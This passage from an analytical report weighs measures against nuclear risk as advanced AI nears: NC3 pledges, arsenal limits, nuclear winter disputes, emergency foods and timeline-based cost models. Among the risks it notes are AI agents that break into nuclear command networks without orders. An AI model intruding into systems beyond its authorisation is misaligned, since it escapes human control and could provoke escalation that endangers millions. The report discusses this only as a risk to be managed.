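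A rule of this kind could take effect the day leaders announce it. It would help least where AI shapes the advice rather than the order.

### Pledges not to attack NC3

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to interfere with each other's NC3, at least by cyberattack and perhaps by any means. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several crises. But the agreement mainly covers reactors and fuel plants rather than command posts. Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the fighting in 2025, though India denied hitting one suspected storage site.

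From 1972, arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow included a narrower rule, which forbade interference with the satellites and other equipment that each used to check the other's compliance. Some of those satellites also warned of missile launches. The last such provision lapsed with New START in February 2026. No comparable pledge covers NC3 as a whole, and the 1971 accord only requires the two governments to report interference.

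A broad pledge would be hard to keep because, in a conventional war, each side would want to disable satellites and radars that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Spies also enter networks to collect information, and a defender may not be able to tell spying from preparation for sabotage. A pledge would be more believable if it covered only actions that disable or alter systems mainly serving nuclear forces, such as the links that carry launch orders.

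A promise not to intrude is easier to check than a promise of human control because the victim may find the malware. However, AI agents that break in without orders make it harder to tell who put it there. Commanders who have signed a pledge still have a reason to consult their lawyers before approving an attack on a warning network, which at present they may see as just another military target.

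### Limits on arsenals

Formal limits have the best record of reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but they are among the slowest measures. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev made the declaration on nuclear war that Xi, Putin and Trump later repeated in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, it was followed by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the 1991 START I treaty, which cut strategic arsenals. The two sides completed the START I cuts in December 2001, sixteen years after the declaration. New START was quicker because negotiators could reuse much of the earlier text, but it still took almost nine years from the start of talks in 2009 to the deadline for meeting its limits in 2018.

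China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left out that condition in his Shenzhen statement. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing" for him to do. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still almost three times China's 620.

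Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy, so a state that fears AI-assisted targeting may refuse any limit. This objection is serious for deep cuts but weaker for a freeze at current levels or a limit on the weapons that most threaten a rival's silos. If a treaty replaced multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones and kept the total number of warheads the same, an attacker would have more targets and gain less from destroying each one.

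A political freeze could also begin at once. When the first American–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated the next one. Russia proposed something similar before New START ran out. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers without inspections, although they cannot count the warheads on each missile. A freeze would slow the rivalry that makes preemption tempting, but it would not prevent a false alarm.

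### Assurances between AI rivals

A state that leads in AI can try to reassure rivals that fear its lead will leave them insecure. It could tell them about tests of dangerous models, share some of the economic benefits, or let outsiders monitor its largest data centres. It could also promise to leave their ability to retaliate intact, for example by limiting its space-based interceptors and the sensors that track submarines. The last promise addresses the nuclear danger most directly, and neither side would have to stop developing AI.

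The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build no more than 200 interceptors, a number they later halved, so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. The treaty worked for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build wider defences. Russia has cited that decision ever since as a reason for its new weapons.

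The withdrawal supports Patell and Guest's argument that promises are weakest when one side becomes much stronger. No agreement can remove that problem, but an agreement on visible hardware can still give warning. A country cannot deploy thousands of interceptors overnight, and a rival that sees them going up has time to disperse its missiles. A promise not to use AI for targeting would be much less useful because software gives no such warning.

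Even partial reassurance could discourage an attack. In the earlier example, the declining state's leaders multiplied three probabilities to estimate a 10% chance of facing a hostile and dominant AI power. One was a 40% chance that the leading government would use its power to threaten them. If assurances lowered that to 20%, the total would fall to 5%, and attacking would not be in their interest even if the war itself did them no harm.

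The two governments are far from this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Bessent has said that safeguards on military AI will not stop either country from pursuing a technological advantage, and Washington has added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. At the Asia-Pacific summit, the day before he announced joint guardrails, Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is a more realistic start. It would show each side how the other tests for dangerous abilities without revealing how to build them.

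### How the measures compare

The times in the table are rough estimates of how soon each measure could start to lower the risk once governments have decided on it.

| Measure | First effect | Consent needed | Main route affected | If AI advances fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews covering AI | 1–2 years | One state | Accidents and false alarms | Helps if repeated after software changes |
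| No launch before a confirmed explosion | Days to months | One state | False alarms | Still helps |
| NC3 protection | Months for isolation, years for new equipment | One state | Preemption, inadvertent escalation | Isolation lasts better than repairs |
| Forces that are harder to destroy | Weeks for patrols, a decade for submarines | One state | Preemption | Depends on several ways of hiding |
| Crisis and AI-incident channels | Months | Two or more | Inadvertent escalation, false alarms | Needed more often |
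| Shared rules on human control | Months | Two or more | False alarms | Weaker if AI shapes the advice |
| Pledge not to attack NC3 | Months | Two or more | Inadvertent escalation | Weaker if agents break in without orders |
| Limits on arsenals | Weeks for a freeze, up to a decade for a treaty | United States, Russia and probably China | Preemption, deliberate first use | A treaty may come too late |
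| Assurances about AI | Months for exchanges, years for monitoring | United States and China | Deliberate first use, preemption | Most needed and hardest to trust |

The most promising measures are those one state can take alone. In theory, the best of these is a rule against launching before a confirmed explosion, but it would also be the hardest for military planners to accept, since they have defended the opposite policy for decades. Fail-safe reviews and isolated networks would meet less resistance, so a government that wanted results within two years would probably start there.

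Slow measures are hardest to justify if timelines are short, meaning that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years. A submarine ordered in 2027 might enter service around 2037. A treaty that followed New START's timetable would take full effect in about 2036, and Pimpale estimates that AI could already be making a disarming strike possible by then. Neither would help if the dangerous period falls in the next five years.

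There are still reasons to negotiate. Short timelines may be wrong, and someone who gives them a 50% chance should halve the expected benefit of a slow treaty rather than ignore it. Some of the benefits also arrive early. American and Russian inspectors began visiting each other's bases about two months after New START came into force, nearly seven years before the deadline for the cuts. A government that regularly receives data on its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst. And if war came after a treaty had reduced the arsenals, the two sides would have fewer warheads to use.

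## Preparing to survive a nuclear war

Smaller arsenals would make a nuclear war less deadly, and so would better preparation. Resilience is preparation that reduces the deaths and lasting damage from a nuclear war, but not its likelihood. Much of it concerns food, because some scientists expect a large nuclear war to change the climate so much that far more people would starve than die in the explosions. Others think the climate would barely change.

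### Two kinds of work after the first detonation

Donors and strategists often describe work that takes effect after the first nuclear explosion as "to the right of boom". *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors, includes both war limitation and resilience under this label. War limitation tries to stop a nuclear war from growing, for example by keeping leaders in contact so that they can agree to stop firing. Resilience helps people survive whatever explosions occur. War limitation usually needs some cooperation from the enemy, while a country can store food or build shelters by itself. Ruhl compared both kinds of work to a car's seat belts and airbags in the 80k After Hours podcast episode *Christian Ruhl on why we're entering a new nuclear age*.

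Ruhl estimates that at most a thirtieth of charitable spending on nuclear issues goes to either kind. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told him he would be surprised if the share were that high. Acton suggested that the neglect is partly political, because people on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war and people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Ruhl accepts that neglect alone is not a reason to fund something.

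### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is cooling and loss of sunlight caused by soot from burning cities. Its main danger is failed harvests. The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more. If enough fuel burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

The harm from soot depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain and snow remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, has almost no rain. Sunlight there heats the dark particles, making them rise further, so they can stay up for years. With less sunlight, the land would cool quickly, less rain would fall, and crops would grow slowly or freeze. Food-exporting countries would then have to decide whether to keep selling food abroad.

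The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the amount of fuel burned, multiplied by the share that turns into soot and the share of that soot that rises high enough. If each of these could be three times higher or lower than the best guess, the estimate of soot could be up to 27 times too high or too low.

### Why some scientists expect a global famine

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock and colleagues found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs dropped on subtropical cities would cool the world for years. Those bombs would have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals.

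In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated the resulting famine for six possible wars, combining climate simulations with models of crops, livestock and fisheries. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, wars between India and Pakistan would send 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and a war between the United States and Russia would send 150 million. The table shows the smallest and largest wars. Most of its results come from The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, in which members of the team described their findings.

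| | Smallest India–Pakistan war | United States–Russia war |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb | About 4,400, each roughly seven times as powerful |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Fall in average temperature | Up to 1–2°C | 10–15°C |
| Loss of sunlight | About 10% over farmland at first | 50–80% |
| Fall in food production | 7% in the first five years | More than 80% |
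| People without food | More than 250 million | More than 5 billion |

The larger wars between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

Xia and colleagues assume that countries would stop trading food for several years, and this accounts for much of their estimate for the smallest war. The world now grows more than enough food for everyone, so few people would need to starve if a 7% shortfall were shared evenly. Most of the 250 million would go hungry because their countries could no longer import enough.

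The figures also complicate Ruhl's argument for concentrating on the largest wars, which he thinks would be disproportionately worse. For each weapon used, the smallest war would leave about 2.5 million people without food and the largest a little over 1 million, because a famine cannot keep growing at the same rate once most people are starving. His argument is stronger if a very large war could end modern civilisation, a risk the figures don't measure.

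### Why others expect little cooling

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same small war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They modelled the fireballs, fires and smoke instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. The 100 weapons produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below Xia's 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather could remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The cooling was small, mostly near the Arctic, and statistically detectable only in the first five years.

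The two sides mostly agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. When Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos placed 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 km in their own climate model, they got effects similar to those in earlier studies. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that the two sides disagree about what kind of fire would follow and how much soot it would produce. Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb of Atlanta, which has less to burn than the centre of a large Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team defended its conclusion in a published reply.

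A third study suggests that the amount of cooling depends on the target. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same war with different software. ZME Science reports that they expected the world to cool by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but little or not at all if only suburbs did.

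*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that scientists' employers help explain the dispute. University scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have questioned it. If a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own people, which some call "self-assured destruction", the case for being able to launch one is weaker. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show that their fire simulations are wrong, and the Livermore result partly supports the university scientists.

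The Los Alamos study did not examine a war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would send up 15 million tonnes of soot even if it produced only a tenth of what Xia and colleagues assumed, and that is three times as much as in the smallest war they modeled.

The most authoritative review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how cities would burn and how people would react. It did not choose between the two camps or estimate the chance of a nuclear winter. The National Academies disclose that the US agency overseeing the weapons laboratories paid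 for the study. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

### Food after a nuclear war

The world's grain reserves would last about three or four months, and China holds roughly half of them. Storing enough to feed everyone through several dark years would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Even at $1 per person per day, five years of food for 8 billion people would cost almost $15 trillion. Buying that much food quickly would also raise prices for people who are already hungry. Smaller reserves would still give a country time to produce other food. Norway began storing grain again in 2024 and aims to have three months' supply by 2029.

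The quickest new source of food would be animal feed, since livestock eat about a third of the world's cereals. When a blockade cut off Denmark's imports in 1917, the country slaughtered most of its pigs so that people could eat the grain. But members of Xia's team found that, after a regional war, eating feed and wasting less food would help only in major exporting countries, such as the United States, Russia and Australia.

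Farmers could also switch to crops that tolerate cold. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) examined New Zealand, a large food exporter, and assumed all its trade would end. The frost-resistant crops it grows now, such as wheat and carrots, would fall 26% short of feeding its people even without a nuclear winter. In the worst nuclear winter, yields would drop by 61% and the shortfall would reach 71% (1 − 0.74 × 0.39). Meat and milk from grass-fed animals could make up some of the difference, but the country would need a plan, seed and fuel to grow more crops.

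Seaweed could grow in tropical seas even after a large nuclear war. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs. Much of this would be animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat in large amounts. The colder ocean might help the seaweed grow, since the National Academies expect more mixing to raise nutrients near the surface by about 30% for a time. The expansion has only been simulated, and it would need enormous amounts of rope and many boats.

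Factories could make food with almost no sunlight. Paper mills could turn wood into sugar, and bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen could supply protein. Companies already make small amounts of bacterial protein, but nobody has converted a paper mill in an emergency. Other ideas are at an earlier stage. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (2019) describes a first search for toxins in a concentrate made from red maple leaves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) examines balanced diets from such foods after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, but warns that the damage to industry, energy and trade is highly uncertain.

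Access to the extra food would depend on trade. Governments could agree in advance not to ban exports, but might break the agreement when their own people were hungry. Export bans helped triple the price of rice in 2007 and 2008, although the world had no severe shortage. But a deal between Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations let almost 33 million tonnes of food leave Ukrainian ports during the war in 2022 and 2023. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to study emergency foods, argues that governments would be less likely to ban exports if they knew they could produce more food. That is plausible for countries with factories and farmland to spare, but poor importers would still depend on others' willingness to sell.

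### Shelters, power and communications

Shelters mainly protect people from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind of an explosion near the ground. Fallout's radiation drops to about a tenth of its level one hour after the explosion by seven hours, and to about a hundredth by two days, so sheltering in basements with a few days' water could save many people. Switzerland has required shelters since the 1960s and now has enough places for its whole population, but shelters would not prevent a famine.

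A nuclear explosion high above a country can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electrical equipment over a huge area. Large replacement transformers often take two to four years to arrive, so utilities would need spares before a war. Generators could keep water pumps running, and shortwave radios could carry instructions if phones and the internet failed. Food production also depends on power, since factories need it to make fertiliser, sugar and protein.

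The costs and times in the table are rough.

| Preparation | Cost | Time needed | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Tens of trillions of dollars for several years' food | Years to build up | Proven for a few months' supply |
| Eating animal feed | Low before a war | Weeks to months | Done in wartime, never worldwide |
| Cold-tolerant crops | Mainly seed and planning | At least one growing season | Familiar crops, but only modelled for a nuclear winter |
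| Seaweed | No reliable figure | 9–14 months to reach a large scale | Established farming, with rapid expansion only simulated |
| Industrial foods | High for new factories | Months for converted mills, years for new plants | Small plants exist, emergency conversion untested |
| Trade agreements | Low | Months to years | Untested after a nuclear war |
| Shelters | Hundreds of dollars a place or more | Decades for a whole country | Built in Switzerland and Finland |
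| Backup power and radios | Varies widely | Days for radios, years for large transformers | Familiar equipment, but little tested against a nuclear pulse |

### Published estimates of cost-effectiveness

In 2016 Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated that planning and research on emergency foods would save a life for at most $400, compared with the roughly $5,000 that the best malaria charities spend. They assumed a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cut the world's food supply by about 10% and kill around 500 million people. Such disasters included regional nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and extreme weather.

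Later papers by Denkenberger, Pearce and others compared this work with research on making advanced AI safe, in terms of their effects on humanity's long-term future. One model gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on emergency foods than on AI safety, and 86% for the hundred-millionth dollar. A similar comparison for preparing to live without electricity gave 88% for the thirty-millionth dollar when a poll supplied some of the inputs, but 50% when a co-author supplied them. The results therefore depend heavily on personal judgements, and the researchers say that flaws in their models should lower confidence further.

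The cost per life saved is roughly C ÷ (p × w × D × s), where C is the cost of the programme, p is the chance of a large nuclear war while the programme remains useful, w is the chance that a severe winter follows, D is the number of people who would otherwise starve, and s is the share of them the programme would save. Suppose a $100 million programme stays useful for 20 years and 5 billion people are at risk.

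| | Optimistic | Cautious | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war over 20 years | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a severe winter | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Share saved by the programme | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost per life saved | $2 | About $670 | About $6,700 |

The optimistic case uses the 1% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war cited in the maple-leaf study, which Pearce worked on. The cautious cases use the superforecasters' yearly risk of 0.05%, which is still generous because it includes wars too small to cause a severe nuclear winter. The least certain number is the share saved, because nobody knows whether governments would follow such a plan after a nuclear war. Denkenberger's organisation would do some of this work, so independent estimates would be valuable.

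Doubt about nuclear winter weakens the case for emergency foods but does not remove it. The foods would also help after a large volcanic eruption, such as Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. New Zealand's 26% shortfall in frost-resistant crops would come from lost trade rather than cooling. However, critics point out that nobody knows how to prepare for many of the other effects of a nuclear war, such as the collapse of governments.

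### Whether preparation would weaken restraint

If a nuclear war seemed survivable, leaders might take more risks or build more weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said research on nuclear winter influenced his decision to reduce the Soviet arsenal, so a plan that made famine less frightening could have the opposite effect.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that this would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of emergency foods. They reasoned that research on nuclear winter had raised the expected death toll of a war roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and they attributed all of this to fear of nuclear winter. The expected damage fell by only about 10%, because the weapons aimed at less populated places would have been cut first. By this reasoning, a rise of about 1,000% in the expected death toll had led to a 10% reduction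 in damage, a ratio of 0.01.

The result depends on how well the preparation works. Suppose a war would kill 1 unit of the population directly and 9 more through famine. If preparation prevented the whole famine but the missing weapons returned, the death toll would be 1.11 units instead of 1, which would cancel about 1% of the gain from preparing. If preparation saved only half of those who would otherwise starve, the toll would be 6.1 units instead of 5.5, which would cancel about 14% of the gain.

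The estimate also assumes that preparation would not make war more likely, because leaders in a crisis would give little thought to countries outside the fighting. Critics reply that nobody knows this, and that fear of a global famine might restrain leaders indirectly by strengthening the taboo on nuclear weapons. The critics also see no way to tell how much of the 20% reduction came from nuclear winter research, or what governments would have done in the 1980s if they had already had food plans.

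If preparation saves a share s of the people a war would otherwise kill, it raises expected deaths only if it multiplies the chance of war by more than 1/(1 − s). A plan that halved the death toll would have to more than double the chance of war to do net harm, while a plan that saved 10% would have to raise it by just over 11%. A weak plan that leaders trusted too much could therefore be worse than none. People in the target cities would bear the extra risk of war and gain little from emergency food.

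Ruhl considers the worry valid but replies that wars can start by accident, when no leader has calculated who would survive. He adds that shelters might discourage an attack by making the attacker less sure of what its weapons would achieve. Food plans seem least likely to encourage a war when countries without nuclear weapons, such as New Zealand, make them, because their governments never have to decide whether to launch.

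## Prevention or resilience when advanced AI may be near

Treaties, fail-safe reviews and emergency food plans take time to set up, and advanced AI may arrive before some of them are ready. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and effort do the most good, conclude that all work on nuclear risk has lost much of its value. Others reply that the last years before advanced AI could be the most dangerous. Which view is right affects how much to spend on nuclear risk and whether to spend it on preventing a war or preparing to survive one.

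### The argument from short timelines

If advanced AI will either end the danger of nuclear war or change the world so much that today's precautions stop mattering, nuclear work can do good only before that AI arrives. At a yearly risk of 0.25%, which matches the median expert forecast, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is about 7.2% over 30 years but only 1.2% over five. Someone who used to expect advanced AI in 30 years and now expects it in five therefore has about a sixth as much nuclear risk left to reduce. Expecting AI sooner also makes AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, more urgent.

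The argument works only if advanced AI is coming soon, it would end or transform nuclear risk, and the yearly risk doesn't rise in the meantime.

### Whether advanced AI would end nuclear risk

*Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* makes the hopeful case for advanced AI. If the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls, a war will happen eventually, so civilisation needs a way to end the risk. (At 0.25% a year, the chance of war reaches one half after about 277 years.) The essay describes two possibilities. Societies may become more peaceful as they develop, or a new technology such as advanced AI may remove the danger.

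*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) assumes that emergency foods would stop being useful once AGI arrives, because AGI would either destroy humanity or provide technology good enough to survive the loss of farming.

But AGI could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous if it let one power disarm another, a possibility raised in a Lawfare article. Today's warheads would still exist when a laboratory announced AGI, and dismantling them would take years even if every government agreed. The Industrial Revolution transformed society too, but states, religions and the campaign against slavery all lasted through it.

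The premise is plausible over several decades but weak for the first few years after AGI arrives. The argument depends on when nuclear risk ends, which could be much later than the dates in most AI forecasts.

### Whether the yearly risk would stay constant

A yearly nuclear war risk of 1.5% over five years gives about the same total risk as 0.25% a year over 30 years. Nobody has shown that AI would raise the yearly risk sixfold. If AI doubled it to 0.5%, the five-year total would be about 2.5%, a third of the 30-year total.

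There are good reasons to expect some increase in the risk of nuclear war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes two ways in which very fast AI progress could lead to war. In the first, no peaceful outcome is acceptable to both sides, as in Fearon's commitment problem. In the second, such an outcome exists but leaders fail to reach it, perhaps because they misjudge their position and hold out for a better deal, or because they lack the time to build trust in an untried arrangement. Some leaders might also personally gain from a war that let them consolidate power with AI.

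The essay suggests that failures of this second kind are probably easier to prevent. This is a reason to favour crisis channels and assurances between rivals, which would be most useful in the few years that, according to the argument from short timelines, are too brief to matter.

### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 for advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the earliest detailed one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

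They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The forecast also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

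Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis said it was five to ten years away. In October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention. His standard for AGI is high. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he would like to see whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to the Russian business magazine Inc.

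A panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May is at the slow end of the forecasts. Its median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the survey with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. By the report's own scoring, the previous edition got two of ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

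Recent forecasting results give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This doesn't settle the question, because predicting 18 months of test results is a different task from predicting when AI will be able to do almost any job.

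Someone unsure when advanced AI will arrive should average a programme's value over the possible dates rather than use only the middle one. Suppose AI is equally likely to end nuclear risk in 2, 5 or 25 years, and a programme takes two years to set up and then works for up to 20. It would be useful for 0, 3 or 20 years, an average of 7.7, whereas using only the middle date gives 3. Nuclear work therefore keeps much of its value unless one is confident that AI will arrive soon.

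### A model for comparing programmes

The benefit of a programme is roughly

r × (T − t) × h × a

where r is the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe, T is the number of years until AI ends that risk, t is the lead time before the programme starts to work, h is the share of the harm it then avoids, and a is how much the money adds to the chance of success.

Suppose AI doubles the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.25% to 0.5%, and five years are left. A prevention measure takes two years to start working and then cuts the risk by 20% for the remaining three. If governments adopt it, the total risk falls by 0.5% × 3 × 0.2, or 0.3 percentage points. A donor can only make adoption more likely. If the donor's money raises the chance of adoption by 15 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045 percentage points.

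The 20% cut and the 15-point increase are the median expert's figures in the survey by Williams and colleagues, for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, backed by a $500 million campaign. The doubled risk and the two-year lead time are invented. The superforecasters put the yearly risk at 0.05%, the cut at 10% and the increase at 3 points. With those figures, and the risk again doubled, the benefit is only 0.0009 points, a fiftieth as much.

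A measure's lead time also matters less if the risk is highest just before advanced AI arrives, and more if it is highest now. If the same 2.5 points of risk were spread over five years as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, a measure with a two-year lead time would miss only the first 0.3 points. It would lower the total by 0.44 points instead of 0.3.

### A food programme in the same model

A food programme doesn't change the chance of war, so the share of harm it avoids depends on the deaths it prevents if war occurs. Suppose the average nuclear catastrophe kills 200 million people directly and has a 30% chance of causing a famine that kills 3 billion more. The 30% accounts for both the chance that the war is large enough and the chance that its soot cools the climate severely, which scientists dispute. The expected death toll is then 1.1 billion, including 900 million from famine.

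A programme that saves 5% of the people who would otherwise starve prevents 45 million of those expected deaths, or 4.1% of the total. If it is ready after one year and the money has an 80% chance of producing plans that governments can use, its benefit is 0.5% × 4 × 0.041 × 0.8. This is equivalent to lowering the risk of war by about 0.065 percentage points, 45% more than the prevention campaign achieves.

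One year is a realistic time in which to make plans, but not to build factories. Denkenberger and colleagues think that making sure leaders know about emergency foods would cost very little and could still help a great deal, while pilot plants for new processes usually cost $1–20 million each. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, examined an extreme case in which all farming stops at once and can't restart. He found that at least some countries might be able to produce enough edible microbes and chemically synthesised food to feed their people before their stocks ran out. Designing and testing the factories in advance would improve the odds, as would larger crop stocks. A half-finished programme would therefore still be useful, unlike an unsigned treaty.

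### Where the ranking changes

Both programmes face the same yearly risk, so it cancels out of the ratio of their benefits. People who put the risk at 0.05% should rank the programmes the same way as people who put it at 1%, if they agree about everything else. The ranking depends on lead time, harm avoided and the chance of success. The table changes one input at a time and assumes that both programmes cost the same.

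| Input | Value used above | Prevention does more good if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starving whom the food programme saves | 5% | Below 3.4% |
| Chance that a nuclear catastrophe causes a famine | 30% | Below 9% |
| Food programme's lead time | 1 year | Over 2¼ years |
| Food programme's chance of success | 80% | Below 55% |
| Prevention measure's cut in risk | 20% | Above 29% |
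| Prevention measure's lead time | 2 years | Under 7½ months |
| Points that money adds to the chance of adoption | 15 | Above 22 |

Small changes to these estimates can reverse the result, and the true values could differ from them by far more. If the food programme saved 0.1% of the starving, the prevention campaign would do about 34 times as much good. If the superforecasters are right about fail-safe reviews, the food programme would do about 15 times as much good as the campaign. The 5% figure most needs better evidence, because nobody has tried such a programme after a nuclear war.

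Costs probably differ as well. A food programme might need $100 million, while Williams and colleagues asked about a $500 million campaign. At those costs, the food programme would do more good per dollar if it saved more than 0.7% of the starving.

The date of advanced AI still affects the ranking, because it determines how much a longer lead time matters. If the food programme saved 4% of the starving, it would rank above prevention only if AI arrived within about nine years. Short timelines favour whichever programme takes effect sooner, which may be prevention, since a government can change its launch plans in days.

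The ranking also depends on who is spending the money. A donor has to persuade a government to hold a fail-safe review, but the government can order one itself. Suppose one government's review achieved half the 20% cut in risk that the experts expected from reviews in all nine nuclear-armed states. It would then avoid 30% of a year's risk over the three remaining years. A food programme that was certain to go ahead would avoid about 16% of a year's harm over its four years. With these numbers, a nuclear-armed government should start with prevention, though a donor might reasonably choose food. A country without nuclear weapons has fewer ways to prevent a nuclear war, so it has more reason to prepare for one.

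### A war's effect on who builds advanced AI

The model counts only deaths. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, argues that most of a nuclear war's damage to humanity's future would be indirect. He imagines a war with Russia that destroys most of the economies of NATO countries, along with their chip supply, just before somebody builds AGI. China would then dominate the world and AI development. He thinks this could greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, even without a severe nuclear winter. He also fears that states with secret biological weapons would be much more likely to release them in an all-out war.

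Even one nuclear explosion might have some of these effects. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) suggests that such an explosion could make countries more suspicious of each other, which would speed up the AI race and make safe development less likely. A larger war could delay AI by destroying chip factories and power grids. The delay might leave more time for safety research, but frightened governments might use that time less well.

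The philosopher William MacAskill thinks survivors of a catastrophe would probably be less trusting and less cooperative. He also thinks democracy is unusually widespread today and might not recover. Other effective altruists are less sure, because many democracies might survive a nuclear war relatively well, and democratic government may have arisen independently about four times, which suggests it could arise again. The evidence comes from a rough count of 74 past civilisations, so it can't support much confidence either way.

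To estimate the long-term damage from a full-scale nuclear war, Denkenberger and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. The eight who answered thought on average that such a war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 42%. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED, which ran the survey. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, put the loss at 7% in his own version of the model. The sixfold difference between these estimates suggests that nobody knows how large the loss would be.

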